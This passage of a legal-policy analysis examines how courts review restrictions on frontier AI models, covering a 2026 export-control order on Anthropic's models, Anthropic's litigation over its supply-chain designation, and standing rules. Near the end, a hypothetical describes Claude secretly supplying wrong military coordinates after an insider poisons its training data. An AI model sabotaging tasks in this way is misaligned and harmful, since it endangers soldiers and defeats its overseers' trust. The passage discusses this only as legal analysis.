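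A delay makes sense if somebody uses the time, for example to build the better filter. Suppose that takes three months. Releasing the model without the filter would bring $3 million of benefit over those months and an expected loss of $1.25 million, so release passes a cost-benefit test. But the chance of an attack in those three months would be about 0.125%, which already exceeds a yearly limit of 0.1%. Under that limit, the commission could justify a delay of three months but not an indefinite one.

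Defenders can also use a delay to repair their systems. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that engineers working on Mozilla's Firefox browser had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and, in a single release, fixed 271 bugs the model had found. But he also reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, and that volunteers and companies had patched only 97 of them. A regulator that held back a model to give defenders time for repairs would need to check that they were making them.

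### The antibiotic ban

The best-known EU case on restricting a product under scientific uncertainty is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster on less food. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people and stop related medicines from working, though nobody had yet proved the link.

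The EU's ban on virginiamycin went against expert advice. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that Denmark had already banned the drug and that the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the Danish evidence. The committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors were not yet using the related medicines, and said the data did not justify the Danish ban. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee dismissed in one line as adding nothing new.

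Pfizer sued, and the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban. The judges accepted that the Council could act before the danger was certain, because precaution is meant to prevent harm. But according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority may not act on mere conjecture or insist on zero risk, and it must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows.

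Within those limits, the acceptable level of risk was a political choice. The court let the Council depart from its committee's advice as long as it gave reasons of a scientific standard comparable to the committee's. Segnana approves because scientists can say how large a risk is but have no democratic mandate to decide whether society should bear it.

The court also took into account that antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse, and that the Council had presented the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. The Council had left four other feed antibiotics on the market, but this was not arbitrary, because doctors also used the banned drugs, or close relatives of them, to treat people.

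An AI regulator could use *Pfizer* to restrict a model even if the regulator's own testers thought the evidence was weak, but it would need to give a proper technical answer to their doubts. In the companion case, brought by the drug maker Alpharma, the court went further. It let the Council ban the company's antibiotic without any committee opinion on it, based on what scientists knew about the same class of drugs. A regulator might similarly rely on tests of a model's predecessor. That would be riskier than with drugs, because a developer can change a model's behaviour a great deal between versions.

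*Pfizer* makes it easier for a regulator to choose a strict aim. In the invented case, EU judges would probably let the commission choose 0.01% instead of 0.1% if it had a scientific assessment and gave reasons. The rule against demanding zero risk would not help the company, because an aim of 0.01% leads to the same refusal as an aim of zero.

### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle, which the Council relied on in *Pfizer*, became widely known through the Rio Declaration of 1992. In it, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. EU courts have since also applied the principle to health and safety.

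The argument is strongest when officials can undo a restriction but not a release. Suppose the company in the invented case wants to publish the model's weights without a filter. The analysts think there is a 1 in 4 chance that the yearly risk of an attack is 1 in 50, and that otherwise it is 1 in 2,000. This gives an expected loss of about $5.4 million a year. A year of research would show which figure is right. Over ten years, the benefit minus the expected loss is:

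- about $66 million if the company publishes the weights now, because nobody can withdraw them if the research shows the higher risk
- about $78 million if the regulator waits a year and allows publication only if the risk is low
- about $84 million if the company instead runs the model on its own servers from the start, and the regulator recalls it after a year if the risk is high

The regulator should therefore make the company wait before publishing the weights but let it offer the hosted model immediately, although the evidence of danger is the same in both cases.

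The result depends on how long the model stays useful and dangerous. If it is neither after two years, publishing now gives about $13 million, while waiting gives less than $9 million. On these figures, waiting is better only if the model stays useful and dangerous for more than about four years. Frontier models lose their commercial lead faster than that, but published weights might remain useful to attackers for longer, especially against hospitals that seldom update their software.

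The main objection is that refusal also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. The table's figure of zero for refusal counts only attacks carried out with the model. If hospitals would have used the model to find and fix flaws that create a 0.1% yearly chance of a similar attack, refusing it leaves them in more danger than releasing it with the filter.

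EU law takes some account of this. In 2018 the General Court annulled restrictions on the pesticide fipronil because the European Commission had not assessed their effects. Under its own guidelines on precaution, the Commission should have examined the consequences of both acting and not acting. An EU regulator that blocked a model as a precaution would therefore have to consider the effect on the hospitals that wanted to use it.

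The objection is weaker when the possible harm is very large. Software companies can recover from a year without a useful tool, but a pandemic designed with a model's help would kill many people. A regulator can reasonably accept many small losses to avoid a disaster of that size if it has some evidence that the model makes one more likely.

### One bank among many

*Bank Mellat* concerned a British Treasury order against a single company, a large Iranian commercial bank. The order, made on 9 October 2009 to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme, required every financial firm in the country to stop dealing with the bank. The statute also allowed milder measures, such as stricter checks on the bank, closer monitoring and regular reports. In the year to March 2009, the bank had issued about $11 billion in letters of credit, which guarantee payment in international trade, and about a quarter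 of them were for business passing through Britain. The UK Supreme Court quoted the bank's estimate that the order cost it about $25 million a year in revenue.

The court struck down the order by five votes to four. The aim was plainly important, but the majority saw no good reason for singling out this bank. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment, called the order "irrational in its incidence". Any international bank might unknowingly finance a shipment for a weapons programme, and the Treasury had left comparable banks alone. Ministers had also given Parliament a justification that was partly inconsistent with the one they used in court.

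Lord Reed was one of the four dissenters, although the majority accepted his account of the test. The dissenters thought that the Treasury should have wide discretion over national security and that it had good reasons for not including every Iranian bank. The judges largely agreed about the law but split almost evenly on the result, which suggests that proportionality leaves a good deal to the judge's discretion, as a vague statute does to the regulator's.

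Winning an argument about unequal treatment does not always reduce restrictions. In November 2011, while the case was still in the courts, the Treasury used the same Act to cut off all Iranian banks. An AI regulator that lost such a case could likewise restrict the competing models instead of releasing the one it had blocked.

### The June order under the four steps

American law did not require the June 2026 export-control order to be proportionate, but the same four questions help in judging whether it was justified.

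Preventing cyberattacks is a proper aim. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the White House called the order "a last resort". But Krikorian points out that the government had published no threshold that the models had crossed. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the government was willing to accept, or whether a milder measure would have reduced it enough.

As written, the order was not well suited to its aim. Foreign attackers could have posed as Americans. They could also have had an American forward Fable's answers to them, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes. The order kept them away from Fable only because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

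The order's effect depends on what other models attackers could use. Krikorian cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had two models each attempt a simulated attack ten times. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it three times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model was better at it, and Mythos Preview predates the two models that the Commerce Department restricted. Krikorian also mentions two Chinese models with published weights that came out around the same time, but he does not claim that they matched Mythos. He concedes that the order may have gained some time.

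Many of those who lost access played no part in the danger. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable into its products. It employs developers in Canada, and its lawsuit over the order cites an independent reviewer who thought the government's action disproportionate, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. More than 80 security specialists objected that the shutdown deprived defenders of tools without removing the threat. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Some of the critics were not entirely detached, since Anthropic had given Moussouris the research and asked for her view, and Mozilla had worked with Anthropic. But defenders' losses should still count in the decision, and the government has published no estimate of them.

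The government could answer that it restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. That answer is weak if, as the lawsuit alleges, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, because officials could have foreseen that a company unable to sort its users by nationality would shut down the whole service.

The R Street Institute also says that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. This resembles the majority's objection in *Bank Mellat*, because the danger may have come from a whole class of models. The government could reply, as the dissenters did, that it did not have to restrict every model at once. It could also argue that the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model, and it did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks. Either explanation might satisfy a court if the Commerce Department had evidence for it,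 but none is public.

The order looks weakest at the necessity step. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes responses that get stricter as the risk grows. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help with misuse, the response would be narrower access and better logging. Temporary restrictions would apply to models with dangerous abilities and safeguards that users can get round, and emergency orders would apply to acute threats. Rasser, who works on technology at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, says that his argument holds even if the government was right about the danger.

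The government accepted milder measures within 18 days, but this does not prove they were available on 12 June. Anthropic needed time to build the new filters. It also disputes the government's claim that it refused to cooperate, saying that nobody genuinely asked it to. If the government is right, a short suspension may have been the only way to get the filters.

Even so, Commerce could have written a narrower order without Anthropic's help. It could have exempted the company's foreign staff from the start, set an expiry date and allowed a day or two to arrange access for hospitals and other defenders. None of these changes would have helped an attacker much. On the public evidence, a suspension of a few days might have been proportionate, but an open-ended order covering identified employees was not.

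Rasser wants Congress to require proportionality, with a 72-hour emergency review and a written decision within 30 days. Restrictions would lapse without an independently validated finding. This condition would probably have prevented some of the June order's excesses, but it might also have ended the ban on virginiamycin, since the EU's independent scientists thought the evidence was too weak. Rasser's scale of responses also depends on terms such as "moderate" and "acute", which Congress or the agency would have to define in advance.

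## A worked example: the court ruling in Anthropic v. Department of War

On 27 August 2026 a federal judge applied most of these tests to a government decision against an AI developer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label to keep sabotaged equipment out of military computer systems. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation unlawful. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation that the department had made under a different statute in the same dispute.

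Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Her account of the technology therefore comes largely from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government did not rebut with its own evidence.

### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance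 law. It also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

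In a social media post at 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic the following day. It barred the company from supplying the military's national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor.

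More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue because of them. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, so most of that loss remained a forecast.

### Open disagreement and hidden sabotage

Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went further than the other measures. A firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute authorised this. It asked the court to assume that, because Hegseth had no power to order the ban, he had not meant what he wrote. Judge Lin refused. The order took effect immediately, Hegseth never withdrew it, and the department could enforce it by quietly giving contracts to other firms. If courts could not review orders that officials had no power to give,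 they could never strike down an *ultra vires* act.

The designation relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed out of concern that the global technology trade exposed the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, argued in a four-page memo that the company's terms met this definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto". Lin held that the definition covers covert acts and so did not apply to Anthropic, which had stated its terms openly.

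The government's better argument was that Anthropic's behaviour was a warning sign. It said a company that attacked the department in the press might later tamper with a model to get its way. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. The government said the court should defer to its expertise in predicting such risks.

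Lin accepted that national security decisions deserve deference, but she found no articulable basis for expecting a company that disagreed openly to commit secret sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company. If distrust were enough, the department could treat any stubborn supplier as an adversary.

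In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief for the government in the parallel case. The uncertainty is a real problem, since a commander needs to know whether a tool will work. It justifies buying from another supplier, which the ruling allows, but not calling this one an adversary.

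### No warning and no emergency

Judge Lin held that the US Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing because it had lost the right to compete for government work as well as suffering damage to its reputation. Damage to reputation alone does not entitle a company to a hearing. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

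That basis contained a serious mistake. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, a model does not change once it is installed on the department's systems, and the company cannot access, alter or switch it off. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

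The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. But the department decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear Anthropic first. The lawyers also said that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards or go to court. Lin replied that a later hearing is enough only if the government has a strong reason not to hold one earlier.

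Finally, the government pointed out that § 3252 lets it limit what it discloses. That argument was weak here because the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. Lin did accept that many designations under this statute could lawfully be made without warning, for example when the danger is urgent or the target is a foreign entity without constitutional rights.

### The wrong official and the missing alternatives

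Section 3252 lets the Secretary skip the usual procedure for excluding a contractor, but he must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees beforehand which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

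Michael wrote the assessment instead of the intelligence official, although Michael was responsible for research and engineering. He explained that his office had taken over such work on AI during reorganisations in 2025. Judge Lin responded that he had not said the regulations had changed or the intelligence official was unavailable. The choice of official mattered because Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic, and a negotiator is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous or just difficult to negotiate with.

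Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to Congress discuss any such measure. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules. The government later argued that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

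The government called these errors harmless. Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and that better information might have changed the mind of even a Secretary committed to his decision. Otherwise, an official could excuse a failure to listen by showing that he had never intended to listen.

### A memo written in one business day

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's memo supporting it is dated the following Monday. The department's earlier records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's report written two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the claimed risks. Judge Lin inferred that officials had assembled the record to justify a decision already made.

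The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official may prefer a result before the process is complete. But in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined once.

The justification also kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern". The government's conduct did not fit its stated fears. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a deal, and in April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

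Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the military had accepted the restrictions for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The President and the Secretary had also posted unusually clear evidence of their motives online.

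Michael's email could also mean that the department was using the designation to force Anthropic to accept its terms. That would be closer to hard bargaining than to punishment, but Congress did not give the Secretary this power as a way to win contract negotiations.

### What Anthropic lost and the government kept

Anthropic also claimed that the President's order to all agencies was *ultra vires* on the separate ground that he had no constitutional authority to issue it. This claim failed because, under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had said too little about the limits of his constitutional powers. The loss made little practical difference, because Judge Lin had already found the order retaliatory and agencies could not carry it out.

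Anthropic lost one of its claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because it had not shown that the agencies had made final decisions. It lost every claim against a few bodies that had taken no part, such as the Federal Reserve Board.

The government had asked the court to leave the designation in force while the department corrected any breaches of the Administrative Procedure Act, as in *Hesai*. Lin refused because the department had exceeded its powers as well as skipped steps. According to MeriTalk, her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

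### The second designation

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a similar statute from 2018, and the company challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that on 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation. They thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

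| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |

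According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the word does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprinted American news report, quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

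The wording of the two statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about the department's power, but not why the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, which arose from largely the same events. The courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin treated the two disputed limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, while the D.C. Circuit relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a developer can train a model to refuse some tasks and forbid others by contract, though only the trained refusals easily fit the word "manipulate".

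Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading would presumptively cover every government contractor. It also says the majority excused the missing procedural steps because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed the decision. This is the losing side's account, but if it is right, the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court had refused to make that kind of guess five weeks earlier.

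The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

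Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. In California, the government appealed the temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August ruling.

### Buying a model and licensing one

The Defense Department was acting as a customer, and customers may turn down a product for almost any reason. If the department stops buying Claude, Anthropic can still sell it to everyone else. A regulator that refuses a release prevents the developer from selling the model to anyone, so unlike the department when it changes suppliers, it needs a legal basis for the refusal itself.

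The case also did not involve test results showing that Claude was dangerous, so it provides little evidence of how far a judge would defer to a regulator whose testers had watched a model break into a simulated hospital network. Lin's findings under the Administrative Procedure Act would not apply to the June 2026 export-control order, which is exempt from review under that act. Only her constitutional rulings, on notice and retaliation, would apply to the order.

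The two cases show how much a few words in a mandate can matter. The same Secretary acted against the same company over the same dispute, and one of his two designations survived because it rested on a broader definition. If an AI licensing statute let a regulator reject any developer it considered "untrustworthy", a developer could not use Anthropic's best argument about the department's power. The steps that Hegseth skipped would protect a developer only if the legislature wrote similar ones into the new statute.

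The D.C. Circuit's reading could also subject developers to conflicting government demands. A regulator might require a filter that makes a model refuse hacking requests, and the Defense Department might then treat that filter as a supply-chain risk because it wants to use the model for hacking. Anthropic has already faced a similar conflict. The Defense Department objected in March that the company's restrictions were too strict, and the Commerce Department objected in June that its safeguards were too weak.

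### If the department had found real sabotage

Suppose the department had tested Claude properly before anyone posted anything. In this hypothetical, testers give Claude 200 planning tasks for a type of operation that Anthropic's staff have criticised, and it supplies wrong coordinates in 60. It does so in only 2 of 200 similar tasks for other operations. Investigators then discover that an Anthropic employee secretly added training examples that taught Claude to do this.

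The designation would now probably be lawful under § 3252, because an insider who secretly corrupts military plans is much closer to the adversary Congress had in mind. But the ban on all commercial dealings would still have no statutory basis.

Anthropic would still have a good claim to be heard before any designation. The department could immediately stop using its own copies of the model without designating anyone, so a few days' notice would do little harm. That might change if contractors were running the same model in systems the department could not quickly shut down, or if a warning would let the employee destroy evidence.

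The department would still need the right official to assess the risk, and it would have to consider milder measures, such as excluding only the corrupted version. But if it had the power to act and had only skipped steps, a judge would be more likely to leave the designation in place while the department corrected them, as in *Hesai*.

Hostile posts by the President would not necessarily defeat the designation either. The government can answer a retaliation claim by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, and test results from before the posts would be strong evidence of that. Results from after the posts would look more suspicious, but Anthropic's engineers could check them by rerunning the tests, whereas nobody could check Michael's claim that the company was untrustworthy in that way.

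The case becomes harder if the model learned the behaviour by accident. The danger to soldiers would be the same, but § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 requires a person, and a court would probably not treat the model as either. The department could stop using the model but might have no power to designate its developer. A statute on releasing frontier models should therefore define the danger by what the model does, so that a regulator can act without proving intent.

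## Getting a decision reviewed in time

No court has ruled on whether the June 2026 export-control order was lawful. The order lasted 18 days, the one customer known to have sued dropped the case once the order ended, and Anthropic does not appear to have sued. Legal standards restrain officials only if someone can bring a case, keep it going and win while the result still matters.

### Suing over an export order

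The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under that Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A lawsuit by FedEx tested how much review remains.

FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day. Commerce can fine a carrier for helping a restricted item reach a blacklisted recipient, even if the carrier did not know it was doing so. In 2018 FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations, after Commerce complained that its screening software caught a name only when it matched the blacklist exactly. FedEx then sued, arguing that the Act did not allow penalties for unknowing violations.

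The department argued that the courts could not hear the case. Judge Bates (2020) disagreed in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, because the Act excludes one route to court and "says nothing about judicial review in general". A company can still claim that an export control is unconstitutional or plainly outside the department's powers, though FedEx lost on both claims.

Bates also discussed FedEx's abandoned argument that the rules went further than national security required. He thought this might be a political question, which American courts refuse to decide. A court might refuse for the same reason to decide a developer's claim that an export order was disproportionate.

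FedEx appealed only on the department's powers. Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, set out three conditions for such a claim:

1. Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
2. The challenger has no other way to get the question reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific statutory prohibition that is clear and mandatory.

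Ordinary legal mistakes do not meet the third condition. Millett repeated an older description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. FedEx's claim failed because the Act required knowledge for some violations but not for the one at issue. The judges also deferred to the department on national security.

A Chinese cotton mill lost its case the same way that year. Commerce had put it on the export blacklist over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and the mill argued that the Act did not allow export controls for that purpose. Katsas (2022) wrote the opinion rejecting the claim, and he later wrote the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic.

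Several good objections to the June order would probably fail this test. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is a question about what the law means, and an agency that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. The failure to identify the technology is a more obvious breach, but Commerce could rely on the military-intelligence provision instead. The Act does expressly prohibit some controls on informational materials, but nobody knows whether that includes a model's answers.

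The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, also relied on the major questions doctrine, according to Rasser. That doctrine is hard to combine with the FedEx test, because when a statute is unclear, the government loses under the doctrine but the challenger loses under the test. Legion's case ended before a judge had to choose between them.

Anthropic would have done better with constitutional claims, such as a lack of notice or retaliation for speech, because those do not have to pass the FedEx test. The export regulations also let companies appeal many decisions to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, but he reports to Lutnick, who signed the June letter.

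### When the government only asks

OpenAI had even less to challenge when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, the company publicly called the limit a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider launch. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's action is open to ordinary review only if the action completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A request has no legal consequences, and the government would say that OpenAI was free to refuse.

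Courts sometimes treat a request as an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the titles. The Supreme Court ruled that this was censorship, rejecting the state's claim that the commission was only giving advice. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that a regulator may not threaten insurers to punish a lobby group for its views. Both cases depended on free speech, so a developer relying on them would need evidence of a threat and would face the unsettled question of whether releasing a model is speech.

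OpenAI had little reason to seek court review, because the administration cleared its broad launch 12 days after the limited one, sooner than a court would probably have ruled.

EU courts can't annul a recommendation either, but if a developer offers safety commitments in talks with the AI Office, the AI Act lets the European Commission make them binding by a formal decision, which a court can review. Congress could do something similar by requiring officials to put any request to hold back a model in writing, and by letting the developer treat the request as an order if it lasts more than a week.

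### Who may bring the case

A developer can sue if a regulator refuses to let it release a model, because the developer loses sales. In the United States, anyone else who sues must also show an actual or imminent injury that the decision caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992).

Legion could probably have met that requirement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. The government could have replied that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off American customers. But the order's own terms covered Legion's Canadian developers working in Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

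A hospital that objects to an approval has a much harder task. Suppose a regulator licenses the model in the invented case, which has a 1 in 200 chance each year of enabling a serious attack, and such an attack would hit 60 of about 6,000 American hospitals. Each hospital then faces a 1 in 20,000 risk each year. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let the group sue over a much smaller individual risk, from a chemical that damages the ozone layer and gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The court inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop the disease.

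The hospital's risk is larger, but it depends on a criminal choosing to use this model. The Supreme Court is reluctant to speculate about such choices. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it held that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance could not sue, and that money they had spent to avoid it did not count as an injury. A court would probably treat a hospital's spending on better defences the same way.

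*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is the closest case to a challenge to a model's approval. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged decisions that made an abortion drug easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not sue, because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and their predicted injuries were too speculative. The doctors argued that somebody must be able to challenge the agency, but the Court replied that some disputes belong to the political process.

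A rival developer might be able to get a release decision reviewed in court when a hospital could not. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station contest a competitor's licence, because the station might be the only one with enough at stake to point out the regulator's errors. But a rival has no reason to object to a safety standard that is too lax for every developer, because the rival benefits from it too.

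A challenger may also need to have taken part in the regulator's own hearing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to hear objections to a nuclear waste licence from Texas and a local landowner because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. A statute that let hospitals become parties would remove that obstacle, though they would still have to show an injury.

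EU law is stricter still. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a decision that kept the import duty high. The Court of Justice held that the decision did not concern him individually, because anyone might import clementines.

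Anyone could subscribe to Fable, so Legion could have lost on this point in Luxembourg. Legion's contract might have helped, because in *Piraiki-Patraiki* (1985) the Court allowed a challenge by Greek cotton exporters whose existing contracts the Commission should have considered. A hospital could not make that argument. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court refused to hear a case from families who wanted stricter EU climate targets, although they said climate change affected each of them differently. This rule may leave very few people with the right to sue over a danger that threatens almost everyone.

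English judges require only that a challenger have a "sufficient interest" in the decision. In 1993 they let Greenpeace challenge an authorisation for the Sellafield nuclear site, partly because 2,500 of its supporters lived in the region. A judge considered Greenpeace's arguments and rejected them.

### Legion's two-week lawsuit

Legion sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. On 7 July, Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

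If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the State Department had been denying a company's applications to export arms, but it ended that policy while the company's appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment.

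American law has two main exceptions. One applies when the defendant stops voluntarily but might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for the same kind of conduct. Legion could have pointed out that Commerce had reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. Commerce would have replied that it would do so only if Anthropic broke its promises, and that nobody could assume Anthropic would.

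The other exception covers disputes that end too quickly for a court to decide them but are likely to recur for the same challenger. The Supreme Court accepted in *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016) that two years can be too short, so 18 days is surely too short. Legion would have found it harder to show that it was likely to face another such order, since Commerce had never issued one before.

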